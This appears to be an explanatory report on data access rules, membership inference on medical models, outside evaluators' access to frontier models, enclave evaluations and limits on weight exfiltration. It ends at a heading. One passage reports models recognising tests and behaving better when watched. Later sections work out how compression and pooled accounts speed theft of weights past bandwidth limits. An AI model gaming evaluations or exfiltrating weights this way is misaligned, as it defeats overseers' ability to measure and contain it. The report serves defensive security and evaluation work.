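Data services and export authorities exclude different people:

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Someone it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| ONS | Where the researcher is during the session | A British professor visiting Paris |
| Federal Statistical Research Data Centers | Where the researcher has lived | An American who spent the last three years in London |
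| US rule on sensitive data | Where the recipient lives, who employs them and who owns the organisation | A company in Shanghai that wants to license American health records |
| June 2026 order to Anthropic, since lifted | Citizenship or permanent residence | A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa |

A safe room in Nuremberg can satisfy a British data owner who wants to know where a researcher is and who is responsible for the room. It would not have helped the Canadian engineer, because the June order would have applied to her even in a secure room in California. If a new order restricted a model's weights in the same way, an AI company would have to get an export licence for her or exclude her.

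Foreign governments' testers would face the same problem. Before launching Fable, Anthropic had the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, try to get past the model's safeguards. The June order covered foreign organisations as well as individuals, so it would have shut out the British institute but not American officials. The US government could use a similar letter, sent before a model's release, to test the model before Britain did. AI companies that rely on foreign evaluators therefore need a plan for losing them at a few hours' notice, such as a second team of American citizens or permanent residents who can finish the tests.

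## What changes when researchers train machine learning models inside the environment?

Researchers who train a machine learning model on confidential records usually want to take the model with them. The model is a file of numbers that may contain some of the records, and nobody can check for them by reading it. A data service can instead keep the file and let people send queries to the model. The service then has to guard a set of weights, much as an AI company does.

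### What machine learning needs

Training repeats simple arithmetic many times, so researchers use graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating its experiments on medical data would take about 900 hours on one high-end GPU, although many of the models were small. GPUs are expensive, so projects often have to take turns using them. To keep projects apart, the service then has to clear one project's data from the GPU's memory before the next project uses it, as well as give each project its own space on the server.

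Many services traditionally offered only a few statistics programs, such as SPSS, Stata and R, according to DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). Machine learning researchers mostly use Python packages, which change often. Staff have to assess each package for security risks and keep it up to date.

Many researchers also want to import a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on other data, because adapting one takes less data and computing than training one from scratch. Import checks work well for a short script that staff can read, but a pretrained model is usually a large binary file that they can't read directly, and some common formats can run hidden code when someone opens them.

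Under an earlier version of the instructions from Dundee's HIC, staff check incoming models for a suitable licence, malware, and evidence that the developer trained the model only on data that HIC may host. This last condition is hard to prove for a model trained on much of the web. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* also accepts a formal statement that the model contains no individual records.

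UK LLC, the service for long-running population studies, lets researchers bring in AI models, but no model may leave "under any circumstances", because its weights might contain information about participants. Under its policy, last changed in December 2025, applicants must name the model, link to its source and explain how they will use it. They may not bring any data with it, even synthetic data. UK LLC also audits projects, because a general-purpose model can predict many medical outcomes that the project has no approval to study.

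### Why staff can't check a model by reading it

Output checkers usually treat regression results as safe. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that each coefficient summarises everyone in the data, and that even a very large statistical model might have only a hundred or so coefficients. A machine learning model can have millions of parameters. A checker reading 1.5 million of them at one per second would need about 12 working weeks and would learn almost nothing, because a single parameter rarely means anything by itself.

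Some types of model store training records outright. To predict whether a patient will survive, a nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar patients in its training data and reports what happened to most of them, so it must keep all the training records. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as survivors and non-survivors. Many versions keep the records closest to that boundary and compare each new patient with them.

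Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, describe two such cases at PIONEER, a Birmingham service for acute-care data. In the first, a researcher asked to export a file containing several models and their performance figures. One of the models, a support vector machine, contained patients' records nested several layers deep in the file. The researcher had rescaled the values, but had also asked to export the averages needed to reverse the rescaling. In the second, a researcher saved a model's performance figures with a standard Python tool, which also saved the training data. Staff caught both files before they left, and Baragilly and colleagues recreated them with invented patients as examples for other services.

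A dishonest researcher could also hide records among the model's parameters. Ritchie and colleagues consider this pointless with ordinary tables, since the researcher can already see the data. But a complete medical image or genome is hard to memorise and may be valuable, and a model file is easily large enough to hide one. They knew of no evidence that anyone had done this.

### Membership inference

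A model can reveal who was in its training data even if it stores no complete records. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in that data. It works because models' predictions are often slightly more confident for records they were trained on than for new ones.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on patients treated for alcohol dependence, to predict which of them have high blood pressure. An insurer already has a customer's medical details, including her blood pressure, and wants to know whether she was a patient there. The insurer trains 200 similar models, half with her record and half without, and has each one predict whether she has high blood pressure. Ninety of the 100 models trained with her record give the right answer with at least 95% confidence, compared with only five of the 100 trained without it.

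The insurer then enters her details into the clinic's model, which is also more than 95% confident. Confidence this high is 18 times as likely if her record was in the training data than if it wasn't (90 ÷ 5). If the insurer previously thought there was an even chance that she was a patient, it can now be about 95% sure. If it had thought the chance was 1%, it would now be only about 15% sure. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already suspects that someone was a patient.

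Knolle and colleagues measured this risk for individual patients, using seven medical datasets and 200 models for each. Their score is the probability that a model trained with a patient's record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means the attack always works. They calculated the score as

Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₀²)),

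where *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence with the record, *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the same without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They first put confidence on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the score is 0.92.

In every dataset, the attack worked almost perfectly on a few patients, even though its overall success was close to guessing. An average can easily hide this. For example, an attacker who could identify ten patients out of 10,000 with certainty and had to guess about the rest would be right 50.05% of the time.

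People with unusual records were often the most exposed. In a set of mammograms, images showing possible signs of cancer were about 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. The models were trained to predict breast density and were not given labels for these signs.

The risk also grew with more powerful models. On a set of skin images, nobody had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The share of people who did was one in 10,000 with a larger model, one in 1,000 with a third and one in ten with a fourth. The number of parameters does not explain the whole increase, because the third and fourth models had the same basic design but the fourth used more detailed images.

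These attacks usually require the attacker to already have much of the person's record, although some emergency patients remained easy to identify from little more than their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. An attacker can also use a model to fill in a missing detail, which is called attribute inference. In one of DARE UK's examples, an attacker who knows that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma learns from a model that he is probably also overweight.

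DARE UK found no known case of a trained model causing a data breach, but noted in 2022 that health services had barely begun to use such models. The experiments show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often anyone tries.

### How GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML test a model

DARE UK's recommendations came from GRAIMATTER, a project that studied how British data services could release trained models safely. Members of the team had previously interviewed 20 services in Britain and abroad and found that none had a mature process for checking models. They recommended roughly this order:

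1. Before the project starts, the service sets aside some records that the researchers never see.
2. When they want to export the model, the researchers supply it in an open format, with their code and their own figures for its accuracy.
3. Staff run the model on the records they set aside. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it may have overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of particular people instead of general patterns.
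4. Staff check that the file is much smaller than the training data.
5. They read the code to look for mistakes or attempts to hide data.
6. They check that the file is of a common type that they can open and inspect.
7. They simulate attacks and look at the results for the most exposed people, not just the average.

Staff should refuse to release a model that is more vulnerable than the data owner has agreed to accept. They should also refuse standard nearest-neighbour and support vector models, unless the researchers switch to a privacy-protecting version or train on grouped data.

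Checking the file's size catches some common mistakes, such as saving the training data with the model, which a standard regression function in R does by default. But a small file can still contain patients' records, as the support vector machine at PIONEER did. The check is of little use for a large pretrained model, because the model is far larger than the data it might contain. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, while 100,000 hospital records of one kilobyte each take up only 0.1 gigabytes. DARE UK acknowledged that some large neural networks are an exception to its rule.

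SACRO-ML, a free set of Python tools, automates much of this work. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts. The first warns researchers about risky settings before they spend time on training. A decision tree, for instance, sorts people into smaller and smaller groups, and the usual default setting allows a group of one. The service sets its own limits in a file that researchers cannot edit. The software also detects when a researcher trains a model with risky settings and then switches to safe ones without retraining it.

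The second part attacks the finished model. One test is a membership attack like the insurer's, and another assumes the worst case, that the attacker has the exact lists of people who were and weren't in the training data. The attribute test removes one value from each record and checks whether the model's confidence reveals it. It then compares the attack's success rate for people in the training data with its rate for people outside it. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. The comparison is necessary because any good medical model helps people guess at a patient's health, whether or not that patient was in its training data.

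These tests can be slow for large models. SACRO-ML uses a membership attack whose established form needs more than 100 comparison models, according to Knolle and colleagues. If adapting a large model took ten hours on a GPU, training 100 comparison models on that GPU would take about six weeks. A newer attack needs only one or two comparison models, so both attackers and data services can run it with less computation.

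Someone also has to interpret the test results. Ritchie and colleagues found no agreement on how much risk is acceptable, though they noted that researchers export finished models rarely enough for staff to review each one in detail. HIC now runs simulated attacks on models that researchers want to take out, and reserves the right to refuse their release.

Some members of the GRAIMATTER team have since tried to make the process more proportionate. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. They make 28 recommendations, each assigned to a party such as the researcher or the data service. A related *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups models by what they produce, so that staff don't need a separate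 procedure for every new algorithm.

### Release, protect, host or refuse?

A data service has four main ways to deal with a finished model, and GRAIMATTER did not recommend one over the others.

| Option | What outsiders get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release after testing | The model file | The service cannot recall it if someone invents a better attack |
| Release with differential privacy | A model file that reveals little about any one record | Usually lower accuracy |
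| Keep the model and answer queries | Predictions | The service has to run and guard the model, and predictions can still reveal membership |
| Refuse | Published results only | Nobody outside can test or use the model |

Testing before release suits small models trained on broad populations, where knowing that someone was in the data reveals little. It gives less assurance for large models, since staff can test only for attacks they know about. SACRO-ML's worst-case test is meant to account for stronger future attacks, but no test can rule out every such attack.

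Differential privacy limits each record's influence on training and adds random noise. Including a particular record can then multiply the probability of any training result by at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε gives more protection. If the clinic had used an ε of 1, the factor would be about 2.7. Ignoring δ, an insurer that initially saw a 50% chance that its customer was a patient could then become at most 73% sure, instead of 95%.

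This limit applies to each record, but a patient may have several. For a patient with five records, the factor becomes *e*⁵, or about 148, so the insurer could be more than 99% sure. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients' risk exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend setting the limit per patient.

GRAIMATTER warned that adding enough noise to protect people typically made models too inaccurate, and suggested that ordinary methods to prevent overfitting might be a better compromise. The 2026 results weaken that suggestion, because Knolle and colleagues used such methods and still found patients who were almost completely exposed. They also cite recent work in which differential privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. But they think some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for rare diseases, because a model has to learn from unusual patients to recognise others like them.

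If the model stays inside the environment and outsiders can only send it queries, they cannot examine the model file. The service can also restrict who sends queries, how often, and about whom, for example by accepting only queries about real patients. DARE UK argued that with suitable controls, users would receive only anonymous results. This seems too optimistic if the model reports its confidence, because the attack Knolle and colleagues studied needs only one query about the target. A limit of 100 queries a day would therefore not stop an insurer that wanted to ask about one customer. Vetting users and withholding the exact confidence would probably help more.

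Refusing to release trained models is the safest option for the people in the data, but Smith and colleagues point out that other scientists then cannot reproduce the results. UK LLC's ban also means a hospital cannot use a model trained there. A ban needs to define clearly what counts as an AI model, because a regression is both a standard statistical output and a very simple machine learning model. UK LLC's policy does not define the term.

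Developers can also compromise between open release and refusal by sharing a model's weights only with researchers licensed to use its training data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a large model trained on health records and shared in this way. Anything these researchers could extract from the model is data they are already allowed to see. However, they receive a copy of the weights, and the developers have to trust them to keep it safe. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether American repositories can enforce such agreements, since they often lack the staff and legal powers to monitor users.

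For a large model trained on a sensitive group, such as the clinic's patients, combining differential privacy with vetted queries is probably the best choice. Under the European Health Data Space, services will soon have to decide whether a trained model counts as an anonymous result that researchers may take out, a question that will affect most health research in the EU. Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* warns that existing environments have limited tools for releasing models securely.

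### When a data service hosts the weights

A service that keeps a model and answers queries has to run a secure website, decide who may use the site, and pay for it after the researchers' grant runs out. DARE UK suggests that a trusted third party or the research group could host the model instead, but if the model file might contain personal data, the data owner may need a contract with the host. DARE UK also recommends that outside experts test the limits on queries.

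Answering queries gives users black-box access, but data services can also offer something closer to white-box access. HIC can transfer a model from one project to another inside its environment, after checking it as both an output and an import. The second team could then open the model file, examine the parameters and train the model further, but would need HIC's approval to take it out. An AI company would need this arrangement to let outsiders study its weights without giving them a copy.

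Differential privacy can make a stolen copy of a model much less harmful to the people whose records were used to train it. However, it would not help an AI company that wants to protect the model itself, because a copy that is still useful to researchers would also be useful to a thief.

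## How do outsiders get access to frontier models and their weights today?

Most outside evaluators query a frontier model over the internet and have no access to its weights. They usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program submit thousands of questions and collect the answers. The developer runs the model on its own servers, much as a data service does when it hosts a trained model for queries.

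METR (2026), an American nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before the model's release in June. It gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR could not find the limit of its abilities with these tasks. METR also used trends among earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The main problem was a shortage of harder tasks, which access to the weights would not have solved.

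Some evaluators see more than a model's answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information.

### Three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for such arrangements. It combines the type of access (black-box, grey-box or white-box) with the amount of information evaluators get about the model. They also use the scale to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code does not explain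 what any of these requires.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | Best practice |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | The state of the art |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

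The last column gives Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. By their interpretation, a company that lets evaluators only send queries can still claim to follow best practice.

Access at the same level can also differ in important ways. In early 2026, METR got a good deal of private information from the four companies, but reading a model's reasoning still counts as black-box access. A company giving black-box access can also supply a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or switch off the filters that normally block such requests, which gives a better idea of what the model can do.

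Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get also varies, from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

A standard called AEF-1 ties access to the purpose of the test. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Querying a model may be enough to find out whether it can write a computer virus, but probably not to find out whether it behaves well only when it detects that it is being observed.

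### Why answers may not be enough

Apollo Research made this case for white-box access in May 2026. It argued that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their answers less informative.

Suppose a model would cheat on 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never cheats on those. Evaluators would then see it cheat on only 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would measure that 1% more precisely, but evaluators still wouldn't learn that the model cheats on 10% of real tasks.

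With white-box access, evaluators could look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. They could suppress that pattern and run the tests again. If the model now cheated 8% of the time, they would know that the first result was misleading. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

Such results can be hard to interpret because suppressing a pattern may disrupt other things the model does. Evaluators can partly check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns and comparing the effects. They can also make their tests more realistic, which requires no access to the model's internals.

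Apollo's argument is strongest for tests of how a model chooses to behave. It is weaker for tests of ability, because a model that passes a hacking test has shown that it can hack even if it recognised the test, although a model that fails may have done so deliberately. The argument also doesn't show that outsiders must do the work, since developers can run the same experiments. The case for outsiders depends on how far the public should trust a company to report results that might delay its product.

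### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies can give outsiders deeper access by embedding them as evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

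Like a safe room, this lets the company control the computers and know who is using them. It also keeps sensitive material off the evaluators' own systems, which attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

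It is unclear whether the METR team can work on Anthropic's weights. EconoTimes mentions tools, equipment and workspace, but not weights. The comparison with employees does not settle this, because a company that guards its weights well will let few of its own staff copy them. The team might be able to run white-box experiments through internal tools without opening the weights file.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors advance faster.

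METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts with full access were unsure.

Less was redacted from METR's lighter reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report without the new access. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it redacted nothing. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably have more to leave out, so a report with no redactions may simply mean that the evaluators saw little.

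Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks, but American bank examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that needs the company's computers, offices and permission depends on it to some extent. By 15 December, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

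Other companies may also worry about what evaluators remember, a risk that company laptops don't address. METR studied models from four competing developers in early 2026, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

### Testing a model inside a hardware enclave

A hardware enclave lets an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a model trained on them will get misleadingly high scores. With an ordinary API, the developer receives every question in plain text.

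OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic provided a model, and the institute provided biology questions and the code to run the test. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. After both sides approved the code, the enclave ran it and produced certificates proving that it had run nothing else. The test took less than two hours once the model and the questions were in place.

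OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small-scale experiment in which GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model. The questions were a five-row sample of a public dataset. Because both the model and the data were public, no one had secrets at stake. The trial did not establish how an evaluator could tell whether a company had swapped the model under audit for another, a check that Beers and Toner left to future versions.

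They nonetheless concluded that companies could no longer use security or intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That conclusion was premature, because the 2024 trial used only five public questions, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

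*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a double-blind test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, tested the model with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

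Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the procedure:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other special powers. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company cannot read it.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and sends nothing if they differ.
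3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the test code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts that contain trade secrets, but the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

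AVERI could not check everything. Gemini relies on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that the check in step 4 would miss some code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build needs a private signing key. And Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

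These gaps weaken the protection of the questions more than that of the weights, which stayed in Google's own cloud. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which was also the model's developer and was not supposed to see the questions. In principle, code that AVERI could not inspect might have copied the questions out without breaking the chip's encryption. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and the arrangement was still safer for AVERI than an ordinary API.

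Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave matched those behind Google's public service. A fingerprint can show that a file did not change during a test, but a company could still supply a version of its model that behaves better than the public one. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove which weights its public service runs.

The evaluators in the Gemini test examined only the model's answers, so they had black-box access with more secrecy. An enclave could also run approved code that examines the model's activations and releases only a summary, but the test did not include this.

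Size is another obstacle. The test used one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding it would require at least 25 such processors, which would all have to exchange data securely. Even so, Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now slow these tests down more than the computing does. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

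### Has any outsider received the weights?

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to protect a benchmark. But they write that many evaluators require and receive direct access to weights for other purposes, such as examining activations or reproducing a test result exactly. Those evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees.

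Some evaluators have worked on frontier weights, but it is unclear whether any of them took a copy away, because "direct access" could mean either a copy of the file or a session on the developer's servers.

Even the narrower statement is hard to confirm. Many Google employees co-wrote the paper, and they are in a good position to know what Google has done but less likely to know what its competitors have done. A company that gave its weights to a government agency might also keep that secret. Isaac and colleagues describe handing over weights as one of the two traditional options for high-stakes tests, but they don't name a company that has done it.

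### A remote service for open models

Researchers can do white-box work remotely on models whose weights are public. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds and Northeastern University leads, runs large open models on shared servers.

A researcher writes a short program with a Python library called NNsight. The program might run a sentence through a model, record the activations in the fortieth layer, replace some of them and record how the answer changes. NNsight sends these instructions to a server that has already loaded the model, and the server returns only the values that the researcher asked to save. Several people can run different experiments on the same copy of the model.

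This is much like remote job submission, except that researchers can experiment freely because nobody has to check the results for confidential information. Researchers could download the weights, but many could not afford to run the models. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the service has hosted, has 405 billion weights in its largest version. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than ten of the processors used in the Gemini test.

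The service is good evidence that researchers can do detailed white-box work without having the weights on their own machines. It provides almost no evidence about security, because the weights it uses are free to download and nobody needs to steal them. A company that offered the same service for a model whose weights are secret would at least have to block requests for the weights.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

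American companies have also promised to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic says one commitment is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams.

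Neither description specifies what the auditors will be able to see. The choice between "auditors or evaluators" could greatly affect how much access they need. An auditor might only check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, which requires documents and interviews but no access to the model. An evaluator checking whether the model hides dangerous behaviour may need its activations and gradients.

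The timetable makes it harder to agree on a common standard. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company may therefore negotiate its auditor's access privately before those standards exist.

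## Could a remote session leak the weights?

A remote session could leak a frontier model's weights, but copying all of them over a slow connection would take a long time. Companies can therefore protect weights by limiting how fast data leaves the system. The same limit would not protect confidential records, and it does not stop someone from copying a model's abilities through its answers, stealing a training method, or using the model to cause harm.

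### Why size changes the problem

A record of someone's birth year, district and diagnosis might take up 50 bytes, which a connection carrying 10 kilobytes a second can send in five thousandths of a second. The same connection can send 100,000 hospital records of one kilobyte each in less than three hours. No speed limit can protect such data, because a connection slow enough to hold back one record would be too slow for any research.

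A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, and a small part of it is usually of little use. The shortest time in which someone could copy the whole model is

time = size ÷ rate.

At 5 megabits (625,000 bytes) a second, a terabyte takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to transfer. The table compares this with two slower connections.

| Rate | Time if the connection runs nonstop | Time at 40 hours a week |
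|---|---|---|
| 5 megabits a second, enough for a sharp video picture | 18.5 days | 11 weeks |
| 30 kilobytes a second | 386 days | 4.4 years |
| A limit of 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 13 years |

These times assume that the connection carries nothing except weights, so a real theft would take longer.

A slow theft also gives the company more time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the company has the same probability *p* of detecting the theft each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 83% for a theft that takes 18.5 days, 2% for 386 days, and about one in 100,000 for 3.2 years. The weak point is the assumption that the chance of detection each day is independent of what happened before. If the company's monitoring doesn't cover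 the thief's method, a theft that goes unnoticed for the first week may stay unnoticed for the next three years.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the end. A thief who controls many servers, however, could finish before anyone has time to react. A limit on transfer speed is meant to ensure that any theft is slow.

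However, models lose their commercial value faster than their ability to do harm. A copy of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon today could still do so if it arrived in three years, even if nobody would pay for it as a product by then.

### What shortens the time

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second protects a smaller model for less time. One with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 116 days to copy out.

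Compression also helps a thief. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and after some further training it scored only 1.6% lower on a general knowledge test. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although from the usual 16 bits per weight it is closer to 14-fold. If a company already stores its model at one byte per weight, a thief could shrink the terabyte only about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes, which would take 166 days to leave instead of 3.2 years.

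Brown and colleagues think that much larger models might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, which would reduce the terabyte to 12.5 gigabytes and the time to about two weeks. This estimate is less certain because they inferred it from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and did not test how well the compressed model worked.

The number of accounts matters as much as compression. If the company allows each user 10 kilobytes a second, 50 accounts working together can take out 500 kilobytes a second and copy the compressed 144 gigabytes in just over three days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the system.

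A company can also use the formula to calculate a flow limit from the minimum time it wants a theft to take. To make the theft of 144 gigabytes take at least a year, it would have to limit the total flow to about 4.6 kilobytes a second. If it believed a thief could shrink the model to 12.5 gigabytes, the limit would have to be about 400 bytes a second, less than a short paragraph of text.

Under a speed limit alone, an evaluator with access for a year can take out far more data than one with access for a week. A cap on the total amount of data avoids this. At 10 kilobytes a second, eight hours a day, a 20-day evaluation could send out at most 5.8 gigabytes, or 4% of the compressed model. If the company gave each project a fixed allowance of that size, extending the project would not increase what an evaluator could take. The company would also have to limit the total across all projects,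 because 25 such allowances would be enough for a complete copy.

Companies can make a tight cap less restrictive for researchers by compressing the answers they receive. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. This would suit someone who only wants to know whether the model solved a problem, but not an evaluator checking the exact wording for signs of deception.

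### The limits that companies use

Anthropic described a limit of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limit an "egress bandwidth control" and presents it as more experimental than the company's other new security measures. The control restricts the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected to lower the rate over time, until a thief who had already broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

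To set the limit, Anthropic had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why. This made suspicious traffic easier to recognise even before the limit was tight enough to stop a theft.

The limit was still in use in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic did not give the rate in either account. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company still listed the limit among ten controls that August, but redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limit has exceptions or do the arithmetic above with the real numbers.

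OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a different restriction, under which the company's research systems refuse outbound connections unless the destination is on an approved list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. An approved list stops data from going to unapproved servers, but it does not limit how much an approved destination receives. A researcher's remote session would have to be an approved destination, so it also needs a limit on how fast data can be sent to it. Only Anthropic appears to have published such a limit.

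In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want hardware to enforce the limit, because a thief who controls the server might be able to switch off one that runs in software.

The limit also has to sit between the machine that holds the weights and the machine that runs the remote desktop. A remote desktop that uses 5 megabits a second for its picture sends 62 times as much data as a limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows. If the desktop ran on the machine that holds the weights, the company would have to raise the limit to let the picture through, and the time needed to copy the weights out would fall from years to days.

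The company could instead run the desktop on a second machine and limit how fast data reaches it from the machine that holds the weights. The researcher's instructions would go to the machine with the weights, and results would come out slowly to the second machine. The desktop could then display them in as much detail as the researcher liked, because it could show only what had already passed through the limit. A thief would face the same delay whether the researcher worked in a guarded room or at home.

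Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes state attackers with new methods of attack and "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An outside researcher doing white-box work might well fit that definition. If so, a company that invites such researchers in is relying on controls that it does not claim will stop them.

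### Copying a model through its answers

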